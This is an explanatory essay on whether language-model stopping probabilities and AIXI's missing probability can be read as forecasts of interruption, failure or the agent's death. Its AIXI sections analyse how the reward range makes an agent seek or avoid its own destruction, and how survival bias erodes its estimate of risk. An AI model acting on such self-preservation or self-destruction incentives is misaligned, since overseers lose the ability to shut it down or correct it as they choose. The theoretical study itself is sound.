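# Stopping probabilities in AI models: can they be read as forecasts of interruption or failure?

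## What a stopping probability is and what it could forecast

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots, coding assistants and the AI agents that carry out longer tasks all run on such models. Most of these models write one small piece of text at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. One of the pieces available at every step is a special marker that ends the text, so the model always gives some probability to stopping.

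A stopping probability resembles a forecast. A language model may give a 3% chance that the text is over, much as a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain. But a run can also end without the end-of-text marker, because it hits a length limit or an operator shuts it down. It can also finish normally with the wrong answer. Before we can use a stopping probability to infer what a model expects, we need to know how the model produces it and which of these endings it describes.

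### Tokens and the stop token

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary holds roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) describe the process in *Large Language Models*. The model takes in all the tokens so far, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

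The stopping probability is the probability that a model assigns to ending at the next step, given the preceding tokens. Ending is represented by the end-of-sequence token, or stop token, which has a score and a probability like any other token in the vocabulary. When the decoding rule picks the stop token, the software running the model ends the generation loop, but nothing in the network itself switches off.

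The stopping probability is also a factor in the probability of any finished text. In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a text as the product of each token's probability, given the tokens before it, and the stopping probability at the end. They complain in a footnote that many papers leave out this final factor. Without it, the product for "The cat sat" is the probability that a text begins with those words, which is much larger than the probability that the text consists of only those words.

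Chat models use an end-of-turn token in the same role. They process a conversation as one long string of tokens, with markers showing where each speaker starts and finishes, and the end-of-turn token marks where the model's reply ends and the user can respond. A single model may use both markers. Baptista and colleagues print replies from Qwen-2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and some end with an end-of-text token while others end with an end-of-turn token. A careful measure of the stopping probability there would add the probabilities of the two tokens. Reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer, also have an end-of-thinking token. The output continues after this token, because it marks where the working ends and the answer begins, but the model gives it a probability at each step in the same way.

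### How a model learns to stop

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of documents. Developers join the documents with a stop token between them, then cut the result into blocks of equal length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe, which puts a single stop token at each document's true end and then splits the text into sequences of about 16,000 tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the cutting points are arbitrary. A block may hold several short encyclopedia articles or only part of a long one.

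When a training block breaks off in the middle of an article, no stop token marks the break, so the model learns to stop only from the ends of documents. Some of those documents were themselves cut off. The web is full of teasers and half-copied pages, and a page that breaks off in mid-sentence gets a stop token like any other. The training data therefore includes some interruptions, but they are marked as ordinary document endings.

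Training penalizes the model at each token by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Aboulalaâ notes that this is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by stating the true chances. If one in twenty of the documents that reach a certain point end there, a stopping probability of 0.05 gives the lowest average penalty at that point. This is the best reason to treat the stopping probability as a forecast, at least in a model fresh from pretraining.

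A model's ability to learn when to stop depends on whether training penalizes its errors on the stop token. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reports a controlled test of this. The original recipe placed the stop token between documents but ignored the model's errors on it, and the resulting model produced abnormally long outputs. When the researchers restored the penalty and changed nothing else, output lengths fell across the board. The share of outputs that began with the correct answer barely changed, from 69.25% to 69.31%. The model learned when to stop without becoming more accurate, which is a reason to be cautious about judging an answer's quality by how it ends.

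Stop tokens may also teach a model to track length. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Newman and colleagues, who trained some models with a stop token and others without, all on strings of nested brackets. The models trained without it could handle strings up to ten times longer than any in their training data. The proposed explanation is that the stop token leads a model to keep an implicit count of length and stick to the lengths it has seen in training. If so, a rising stopping probability may sometimes reflect how long such texts usually are rather than whether this one is complete.

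Later tuning teaches a model new places to stop. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations, usually to predict only the assistant's side. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one variant trained on every assistant turn and a reasoning variant trained on the final turn and the reasoning before it. The closing marker is normally part of the turn, so the model learns to emit it where a good reply would finish. Models learn the boundary between reasoning and answer the same way. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the base model did not reliably emit the tags around its reasoning and its answer until supervised examples taught it where to put them. Both teams discarded examples that were too long for their training set-up instead of truncating them, so those length limits did not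 cut short any of the replies their models trained on.

Tuning can also change what the stop token means. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), each training example contains an answer followed by a critique. If the answer is correct according to the critique, a stop token comes next; otherwise, a revision does. In a model trained this way, the stopping probability after a critique should carry some information about whether the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whole outputs instead of matching examples, can move the stopping probability even further from the frequencies in the original documents.

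### Three events

A stopping probability might forecast three different things. The first is a natural end, where the model emits its stop token. The second is a cut-off, where something outside the model ends the run, such as a length limit, a time limit or a shutdown. The third is a task failure, where the run doesn't meet the task's test of success, however it ends.

Commercial systems already distinguish replies that end naturally from those that are cut off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers who use the company's Claude models, lists seven codes that can accompany a reply. One marks a reply that Claude completed naturally, another marks a reply that reached the length limit set in the request, and a third marks a reply that filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. None of the codes indicates whether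 the answer is right. The page also notes that Claude sometimes returns an empty reply, two or three tokens with no content, under the code for a natural completion. This typically happens just after a tool has returned its result, when the model treats its turn as already complete.

Multiplication gives a clearer example. Baptista and colleagues asked a Qwen-2.5 model with three billion parameters to calculate 473 × 45. Using long multiplication, the model found both partial products correctly, 2,365 and 18,920, but added them up to 21,385 instead of 21,285. It gave the wrong total as its answer and ended normally with its end-of-turn token. They also list eight answers to four other products, half of them produced with worked instructions in the prompt. Five are right and three are wrong, and all eight end with the same token.

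A run can also be cut off without failing. For example, a reply may hit its length limit in the middle of a courteous closing paragraph, after it has given the correct answer. But if the limit falls in the middle of a command to a tool, the command is useless and the request has to be sent again with a higher limit, so the cut-off causes the failure. Knowing how a run ended is therefore not enough to tell whether it succeeded, and a number that predicts how runs end may not predict whether they succeed.

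Of the three, the stopping probability most obviously forecasts the natural end, since only a natural end involves a stop token. Engineers already use it this way. *Thai Semantic End-of-Turn Detection for Real-Time Voice Agents* (2025) examines how a voice assistant can tell whether a speaker has finished or only paused for breath. One of its methods trains a language model on finished utterances only, feeds it the words heard so far, and reads the probability of the stop token. If that probability is above a set threshold, the assistant treats the speaker as finished. The probability is used here to estimate whether someone else's sentence is complete, not to decide when the model should end its own output.

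### What the number means exactly

A short derivation shows precisely what a stopping probability asserts. Let *x* be the text so far. The probability that a finished text is exactly *x* equals the probability that a text begins with *x*, times the stopping probability after *x*. Dividing gives

stopping probability after *x* = P(text is exactly *x*) ÷ P(text begins with *x*) = P(text is exactly *x*, given that it begins with *x*).

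The stopping probability after a prefix is the share of texts beginning with that prefix that end there, so if 30 out of 1,000 such texts end there, it is 0.03. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives this identity and concludes that the stop token is more than a technical device, because any probability distribution over finished texts determines the stopping probabilities. The stopping probability only compares texts that end at the prefix with texts that continue, so a power cut or a wrong answer affects it only to the extent that such events leave a trace in the texts the model learned from.

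Statisticians have long had words for probabilities of this shape. Survival analysis, the study of how long things last, began with deaths and machine failures. Its hazard is the chance that a process ends at a given step if it has not ended before. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) points out that when time runs in discrete steps the hazard is an ordinary probability and cannot exceed one, which is not so in continuous time. Survival is the chance that the process is still going after a given number of steps. To survive three steps a process must survive the first, then the second, then the third, so survival is a product:

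S(k) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ),

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazards. The probability of ending exactly at step k is the probability of getting that far times the hazard there, S(k − 1) × hₖ.

Take a process with hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at its first three steps.

| Step | Hazard | Still running before the step | Ends at the step | Still running after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
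| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The three ending probabilities and the 0.36 probability of still running after the third step add up to one. The hazard at the third step is 0.5, but the probability at the start of ending exactly there is only 0.36, because more than a quarter of the runs end earlier. A model's stopping probability of 0.5 at step three is the hazard, which is the probability that a text ends at this step given that it has come this far.

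### One step ahead and no further

A language model's stopping probability at step three depends on which tokens the decoding rule picks at steps one and two, so the later hazards are not known in advance, although the table treats them as known. Suppose a model has written "The answer is 42" and gives a 1% probability to stopping there. If it continues, the next token is equally likely to be a full stop, after which the stopping probability is 90%, or the word "because", after which it is zero. Averaging over these continuations gives a hazard of 45% at the next step, which cannot be worked out from the 1% alone.

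If both branches keep the same stopping probabilities for one more step, the average hazard still falls to about 0.08. Nine tenths of the full-stop texts have ended by then, so most of the texts still running are of the "because" kind.

Du and colleagues give the general formula. The average hazard at a step is the average of the stopping probabilities after all prefixes that could have arisen by then, weighted by each prefix's probability. This is usually infeasible to compute because there are too many prefixes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prefixes of ten tokens.

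A model run many times on the same prompt produces replies of widely varying length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. On average, the length that only one reply in ten exceeded was 4.62 times the median for the prompt, and the length that one in a hundred exceeded was 10.77 times the median. The paper attributes this heavy tail to differences between continuations. For instance, a model that has opened a bracket in a data file assigns almost no probability to stopping until it has closed the bracket. If enough continuations have stopping rates close to zero, the chance that a reply runs past *n* tokens falls only as a power of *n*, far more slowly than the exponential decline produced by a single constant stopping rate. A few very long replies can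 then make the average unstable, and *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) recommends the median as a steadier target for predicting a single number.

Diffusion language models are a partial exception. Instead of writing from left to right, they start with a row of blanks and fill it in over several passes. A single pass therefore yields a probability of the stop token at every position, whereas an ordinary model gives one only for the next step. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui, 2026) treats these probabilities as hazards, assumes they are independent of one another once the prompt is fixed, and adds up the resulting survival probabilities to get an expected length. Cutting the row to that length made two such models roughly three to seven times faster with no measurable loss of accuracy. The independence assumption is rough,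 as the "because" example suggests, but it was good enough for choosing a length.

### Whether a model must end at all

Nothing said so far guarantees that a text ever ends. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. If it comes up heads, every later toss is heads too. If it comes up tails, each later step either gives another tails or ends the sequence, with equal probability. The probabilities at every step sum to one, but half of all sequences never end, so the probabilities of the finite sequences add up to only one half.

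A model ends with probability one if and only if its average hazard equals one at some step or its average hazards sum to infinity. Du and colleagues prove this theorem and credit an earlier version to Meister and colleagues. Survival is a product of factors (1 − h), and if no hazard equals one, that product shrinks to zero exactly when the hazards sum to infinity. For the peculiar coin, the average hazards are 0, 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, and their sum is finite.

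Two toy models from the same paper show that a small difference in how fast the stopping probability falls can determine whether a text is certain to end. In the first, the probability starts at 1/2 and then falls off exponentially, to 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. It is never zero, yet only about 70% of texts end. In the second, it falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. These probabilities sum to infinity, so a text ends with probability one. The expected length is still infinite, because the chance of still running after *n* steps is 1/(*n* + 1), and these chances also sum to infinity.

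A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, eventually ends its text with probability one if it has a fixed number of layers. The vectors that represent tokens form a finite set, and a fixed stack of layers keeps everything it computes from them within a bounded region, however long the text grows. The stopping probability therefore never falls below some positive minimum, which is enough to ensure that the text eventually ends. With a minimum of one in a million, texts could average a million tokens, which is why working systems impose length limits. The result also assumes sampling from the model's full set of probabilities, and greedy decoding can loop forever. The theorem provides no evidence about what a model forecasts, because it also holds for an untrained transformer with random weights.

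### Calibration, hidden states and probes

A stopping probability can be judged as a forecast by its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated model gives stopping a 10% probability at each of a thousand steps across many documents, the text should end at about a hundred of them. Calibration applies to one kind of event at a time, so a model could be perfectly calibrated about where documents end without indicating whether its answers are correct.

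A model's hidden state may also contain information that its stopping probability does not show. The hidden state is a vector, typically of 1,000 to 10,000 numbers, that the model computes at each token. Aboulalaâ explains that every token in the vocabulary, including the stop token, has its own vector, and that a token's score measures how well its vector matches the hidden state. The stopping probability is therefore one of many things that one might calculate from the hidden state.

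A probe is a small predictor, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read some quantity from hidden states, such as how many tokens are still to come. A probe may pick up regularities in its training examples instead of anything in the hidden state, so careful studies include a control. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains identical probes on shuffled answers and checks whether the real probe does better. It also notes that even a perfect probe is limited, because the hidden state at the end of a prompt is fixed while the length of the reply still depends on random sampling.

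An overseer who wants early warning of trouble would care most about cut-offs and failures, but the stopping probability is mathematically tied only to natural ends. It could still carry information about them, because a model might have learned, from the documents or from later training, that certain texts tend to break off and certain attempts tend to go wrong. This might show in its stopping probabilities, in its hidden states or, for an agent, in the decision to give up. The question is which of these signals reflects an expectation, and of which event.

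## Missing probability as an agent's estimate of its own death

An agent can forecast interruption without a stop token. If the probabilities it assigns to all its possible next observations sum to only 0.8, the missing 0.2 could be the chance that it will observe nothing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed this for AIXI, a theoretical agent whose probabilities usually sum to less than one. They interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Death here is a cut-off rather than a natural end, because the agent does not decide to finish.

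### Where the missing probability comes from

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. In each cycle of interaction with its environment, the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

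AIXI is not told which environment it is in, so it averages the predictions of every environment that a computer program could generate, giving simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest description is *K* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. After each percept, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it well, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the new weights.

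No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that even an algorithm that runs forever and keeps revising its answer cannot approximate it, although such an algorithm can approximate a version that settles for nearly optimal actions. Theorists use AIXI as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, the reward an agent can expect on average across all computable environments.

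The missing probability comes from programs that output some percepts and then nothing more, either because they halt or because they run forever without producing another percept. Suppose three programs remain in the mixture. One with weight 0.5 predicts that a lamp will be on, one with weight 0.3 predicts that it will be off, and one with weight 0.2 hangs. The mixture then gives "on" a probability of 0.5 and "off" a probability of 0.3, which add up to 0.8. Mathematicians call a predictor whose probabilities can sum to less than one a semimeasure, whereas the probabilities of a proper probability measure must sum to exactly one. The missing 0.2 is called the semimeasure loss.

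AIXI's mixture has to include programs that hang along with the sound ones. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that the programs that hang cannot all be filtered out, because no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures. This difficulty is related to the halting problem, the proven impossibility of deciding for every program whether it will ever finish. A program that has output nothing for a billion steps might be about to output its next percept.

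Without the stop token, a language model's next-token probabilities would also sum to less than one, and the gap would be exactly the stopping probability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure corresponds to a single probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences, in which the missing probability after a string is the probability that the sequence ends there. The mathematics is the same, but a language model's stopping probability applies to the end of a text, whereas AIXI's missing probability concerns the stream of percepts it receives from its environment.

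### The definition and the equivalence theorem

Let *h* be the history of actions and percepts so far, and let *a* be the action that the agent has just taken. Martin and colleagues define the loss at that moment as

L(*h*, *a*) = 1 − the sum of P(*e* | *h*, *a*) over all possible percepts *e*.

The missing probability is the probability that the environment returns no percept. AIXI is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action, so it cannot act again without a new percept. The paper defines this event as the agent's death. The missing probability is a hazard, like a stopping probability, and a semimeasure can represent any sequence of hazards. Computing it from the true environment gives the actual risk of death, while computing it from AIXI's mixture gives what the paper regards as the agent's estimate of that risk.

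Death can also be defined as a state that the agent never leaves, in which it receives the same percept forever. The paper's equivalence theorem shows that any environment with missing probability can be converted into one with such a state without changing any policy's expected reward. The conversion adds a "death percept" that has a reward of zero and repeats forever once it has appeared. Where the original environment has a loss of 0.2, the death percept has a probability of 0.2, so the probabilities now sum to one. Expected reward stays the same because the two environments differ only in the death percepts, which add nothing to the total. For example, an 80% chance of a reward of 10 is worth 8, whether the other 20% brings a reward of zero or no percept at all.

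An agent that maximizes reward therefore treats missing probability as a permanent state of zero reward, even though nobody chose that number. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can take death into account without explicitly representing it. They also see the agreement between the two definitions as a sign that the definitions capture something general about death. This goes further than the theorem, which proves only that the two definitions lead to the same choices. It gives no reason to think that AIXI's missing probability is large where the agent is in danger and small where it is safe.

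### Positive and negative rewards

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, because the agent still ranks its options the same way. When probability is missing, the addition can change the agent's behavior, because the implicit reward for death stays at zero while all the other rewards shift.

Suppose one action keeps the agent alive with a reward of 0.6 at every step, and another leads to certain death, which is worth zero. The agent chooses to stay alive. If the designers subtract one from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.4 per step and death is still worth zero, so the agent chooses death.

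Martin and colleagues prove both claims for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has a value above zero. If rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they run from −1 to 0, so the reward range determines whether the agent tries to preserve itself. Designers can avoid this effect by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

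The paper tentatively suggests a use for this in AI safety. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself as soon as it became capable enough to do so, which might happen before it became dangerous. The advantage is that nobody would have to specify or check for a forbidden action. The paper acknowledges that an agent with an incentive to destroy itself is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to do so is a hard design problem.

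### What an agent learns from surviving

AIXI does not know its true risk of death and has to estimate it from experience. That experience is biased because it includes only steps that the agent survived.

To see the effect, pair a risky environment with a safe twin. The twin keeps the relative chances of all the percepts but scales them up to sum to one. If the risky environment gives "on" 0.5 and "off" 0.3, the twin gives them 0.625 and 0.375. Whichever percept arrives, the twin gave it the higher probability, and the ratio between the two predictions is always 1 − L. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the risky environment by 1 − L at every step that the agent survives:

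odds after *k* steps = initial odds × (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − Lₖ).

The product is the survival probability from survival analysis, which can only fall or stay level. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

An agent might initially consider two hypotheses equally likely, one in which it faces no risk and one in which it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. If it survives 20 steps, the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis fall from 1 to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The agent then gives that hypothesis a probability of about 10.8%, so it estimates a 1.1% chance of dying at the next step.

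| Steps survived | Probability of the risky hypothesis | Estimated chance of dying next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the risky hypothesis is true, the real chance of dying at the next step is 10% in every row, so by step 20 the estimate is about a ninth of the real value.

However, the agent has reasoned correctly. If 2,000 such agents were split equally between safe and risky environments, all 1,000 of the safe agents and about 122 of the others would still be running after 20 steps. About 12 of these 1,122 agents, or 1.1%, would die at the next step. The agent's estimate is therefore well calibrated across both kinds of environment but far too low in the risky kind. An overseer who knows that the environment is risky should not be reassured by it.

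How fast the estimate falls depends on the initial odds and the size of the risk. If the risky hypothesis starts out a thousand times as likely as its twin, the agent must survive 66 steps at 10% risk before it considers the twin more likely. If the risk is only one in a thousand per step, it takes about 700 steps to halve the odds. Indirect evidence, such as watching other agents die, cannot favour the risky environment over its twin, because the others die just as often in the twin.

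Martin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to AIXI itself. In any computable environment, its estimated chance of death goes to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. With a constant risk of 10%, this applies only to the rare agents that keep surviving, since almost all die early. The estimate also goes to zero in a safe environment, where zero is correct, so in the long run it cannot be used to tell whether the environment is safe.

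### The cliff

This loss of caution applies only to risks the agent has taken. In another example from Martin and colleagues, the agent stands near a cliff and can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump, which is certain death. AIXI never jumps. Each step it stays put has a loss of zero, so the odds are multiplied by one and do not change. If the agent initially assigns equal probability to the jump being fatal and being harmless, it will still do so after a million steps.

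The agent thus becomes sure that it will not die, while still treating death as possible if it acted differently. Its missing probability is zero for the action it takes but can remain large for the action it avoids, so using this quantity as a warning would require computing it for actions the agent has not taken. If the agent had jumped off the cliff several times and survived, its missing probability for jumping would have fallen as well.

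### Missing probability as ignorance

Hutter, who invented AIXI and co-wrote the 2016 paper, has since argued with Wyeth that it is just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance as to read it as a chance of death. When a program in the mixture hangs, we can suppose either that the world it describes has ended or that the program has stopped making predictions, as a weather model might when it reaches the edge of its data. In their paper, Wyeth and Hutter write that they are "not aware of strong arguments" that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In a post about that paper, *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025), Wyeth writes that the death interpretation has not been "sufficiently justified".

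Under the ignorance reading, the mixture in the lamp example gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the probability that the lamp will be on, depending on how much of the missing 0.2 is assigned to that outcome. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of allocating the missing probability. Researchers in imprecise probability, the theory of such sets, call this a credal set.

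An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for making decisions. It can assume the worst, rating each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set and picking the policy with the highest rating. Or it can discard the missing probability and scale up the rest, as in the safe twin. If the missing probability is read as the chance of death, the agent counts only the rewards it receives before it dies.

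Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which these rules lead to different choices. At every step the agent picks action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to the number. Action 1 is safe, but action 2 ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. A reward at step *t* is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, so a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

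Under the death reading, an agent that always picks action 2 has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second, and so on. Its value is 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. Always picking action 1 is worth 1, so the agent chooses the safer action 1.

An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst reaches the opposite conclusion. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so it assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the predictions stop. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the value of action 2 greater than 2/3, and summing the series gives 4/3. An agent that instead scales up the remaining probability to total 1 expects a reward of 2 at every step, so it values action 2 at 2. Both agents prefer action 2.

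The table adds a version of the environment with one subtracted from each reward.

| Treatment of missing probability | Rewards 1 and 2: always safe | Rewards 1 and 2: always risky | Rewards 0 and 1: always safe | Rewards 0 and 1: always risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, assume the worst | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, scale up the rest | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

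Subtracting one from every reward reverses the choice only if missing probability is read as death. Under the other two rules, it lowers every value by exactly one and leaves their order unchanged. The sensitivity to the reward range, including the preference for death when rewards are negative, therefore comes from the death reading, not from missing probability alone. With rewards from −1 to 0, a pessimist would expect −1 at every step after a gap and would have no reason to seek a gap.

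Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death reading and the pessimistic reading give identical values whenever the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation is then zero reward forever. The 0 and 1 columns show examples. AIXI's rewards conventionally run from 0 to 1, so nobody could tell from its choices whether it expected to die or assumed the worst about an unknown future.

The ignorance reading also has gaps. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism, and they know of no canonical way to reallocate the missing probability. They describe their analysis as exploratory. A technical advantage of the pessimistic rule is that, for suitable utility functions, an algorithm can approximate the rule's values steadily from below. This generally fails for the death reading when rewards can be negative.

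### What the death reading depends on

Missing probability is an estimate of the agent's death only if the programs that stop do so where the agent would die. Nothing in AIXI's construction ensures this. A short program may print a simple pattern of percepts and then hang, which adds to the missing probability after that pattern whether or not the agent is in danger.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that a persistent shortfall in probability can occur where there is no death to forecast. The task is to predict an endless string of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it. If an adversary chooses the bits to be copied, the standard mixture of programs can fail to become reliably confident about the copies. The same mixture does learn to predict them once its probabilities are scaled up to sum to one, so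 the failure must come from the missing probability, which keeps returning. This does not contradict the theorem that the estimate of death goes to zero, because that theorem assumes a computable environment and no program can generate the adversary's sequence.

The death reading also assumes that the agent would model its own destruction as an end to its percepts. AIXI's hypotheses treat the agent as something outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, and none of them describes the computer that runs it. A program that models a robot being crushed could go on to output a blank image and a reward of zero forever. AIXI would then predict the robot's destruction and the loss of reward with no missing probability. Wyeth's earlier post, *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, allows for the death reading as one possible interpretation, noting that a program that outputs finitely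 many percepts and then hangs "can be viewed as death".

Someone who accepts these assumptions still has to decide whether to count the rewards an agent collects before it dies. The 2016 paper counts them. Leike and Hutter point out that Hutter's original formula gives them no value, because it conditions on surviving forever. Under that formula, always choosing action 2 in the perilous environment would be worth zero instead of 2/3.

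Finally, the shortfall depends on which mixture the theorist chooses. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (Wyeth, 2026) presents a mixture of all computable probability measures, worked out with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, that is itself a proper measure and so has no missing probability. The method runs each program in stages and records the probabilities it outputs, without identifying which programs hang. If a program hangs or breaks the rules of probability, the method keeps what it has recorded and fills in the rest by a fixed rule, so every program yields a complete set of predictions. A computer can only approximate this mixture through successive revisions, but the same is true of the standard mixture's step-by-step predictions. Both mixtures predict nearly as well as any computable predictor in the long run.

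An agent that used this mixture would have no missing probability in any environment, however dangerous. It could still predict its own death by giving a high probability to an endless run of percepts with zero reward.

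## When a stopping probability is a forecast and when it is a decision

AIXI's missing probability forecasts death only under certain assumptions about the programs in its mixture. A language model's stopping probability also needs assumptions before we can call it a forecast, and these concern how developers trained the model. The argument for reading it as a forecast has four premises:

1. Training scored the model with a rule that rewards true probabilities.
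2. The event occurs in the training data, and something marks it there.
3. The present context resembles that data.
4. No later training has optimized stopping for another purpose.

If all four premises hold, a stopping probability of 0.05 means that about one in twenty comparable texts end at this point. A model that has only been pretrained nearly meets them for natural ends. The second premise usually fails for cut-offs, and the fourth fails for most chat models and agents.

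### Why log loss favors the true frequency

Log loss is the negative-logarithm penalty from pretraining. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the texts that reach a certain point end there, and the model gives stopping a probability *p*. Its average penalty for the choice between stopping and continuing is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)], which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when it is above. The penalty is therefore lowest at *p* = *q*. If 5% of texts end at the point, the average penalty is 0.199 for a stopping probability of 0.05, 0.240 for 0.01 and 0.292 for 0.20.

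Real models never reach the lowest possible loss, so this calculation alone does not show that they are calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a predictor can fall short of that minimum and still be close to calibrated, provided no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss by much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model gives stopping a 10% probability in places where 5% of texts end, scaling that probability down would lower its loss, and long training would probably have made such a simple correction.

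In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. The same models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step first. The researchers had predicted this because, in their theory, calibration depends on the model having information about its eventual answer before it starts writing. A stopping probability requires much less of this information, since the event is only one token away, but a forecast of task failure is more like the mathematics case.

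Log loss constrains only the probabilities. The blog post *What does a language model model?* points out that the loss does not determine the size of the underlying scores, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high score for the stop token is therefore not a forecast until the model converts it into a probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

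### What cut documents teach

The second premise holds for natural ends, because developers put a stop token after each document in the pretraining data. It fails for the cuts they make when they divide the data into blocks. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, illustrate this with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a block length of eight. Joining the documents and cutting the result into blocks splits three of them. A more careful packing method splits only the first, which is too long for one block.

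Suppose 1,000 documents reach a certain point and a block boundary cuts 20 of them there. The model trains on the other 980, of which 49 end at that point. Because the boundaries fall at arbitrary places, the missing 20 are a fair sample, and the model still learns the correct stopping probability of 5%. Statisticians call the missing cases censored, because we know they reached this point but not what came next. The model learns nothing about the 2% risk of a cut, because no token represents a cut and training therefore can't penalize a wrong probability for it.

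Cut documents can still damage a model's output without teaching it to forecast cut-offs. Ding and colleagues give the example of a program whose variables are defined in one block and used in the next, so a model sees the second block as code with undefined names. Models trained with the careful packing method scored 4.7% higher on reading comprehension and made up to 58.3% fewer statements that contradicted or went beyond the text they were given.

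Discarding texts that exceed the length limit raises the stopping probability a model learns. Suppose 1,000 replies reach a certain point, 50 end there, and 100 of the others later exceed the limit. If developers discard those 100, the training data contain 50 endings among 900 replies, and the model learns a stopping probability of 5.6% instead of 5%. Every remaining reply that reaches the last permitted token ends there, so the calibrated stopping probability at that token is one. This probability reflects only which natural endings the developers kept, even though it looks like a forecast of the length limit.

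Reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own outputs, raises the same issue. In one run in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of responses initially hit the limit of roughly 8,000 tokens. One remedy the report tests is to mask cut-off responses, which excludes them from the training update. However common they are, masked responses cannot raise or lower any token's probability, so the model learns only from responses that finished, much as AIXI cannot learn from its own death.

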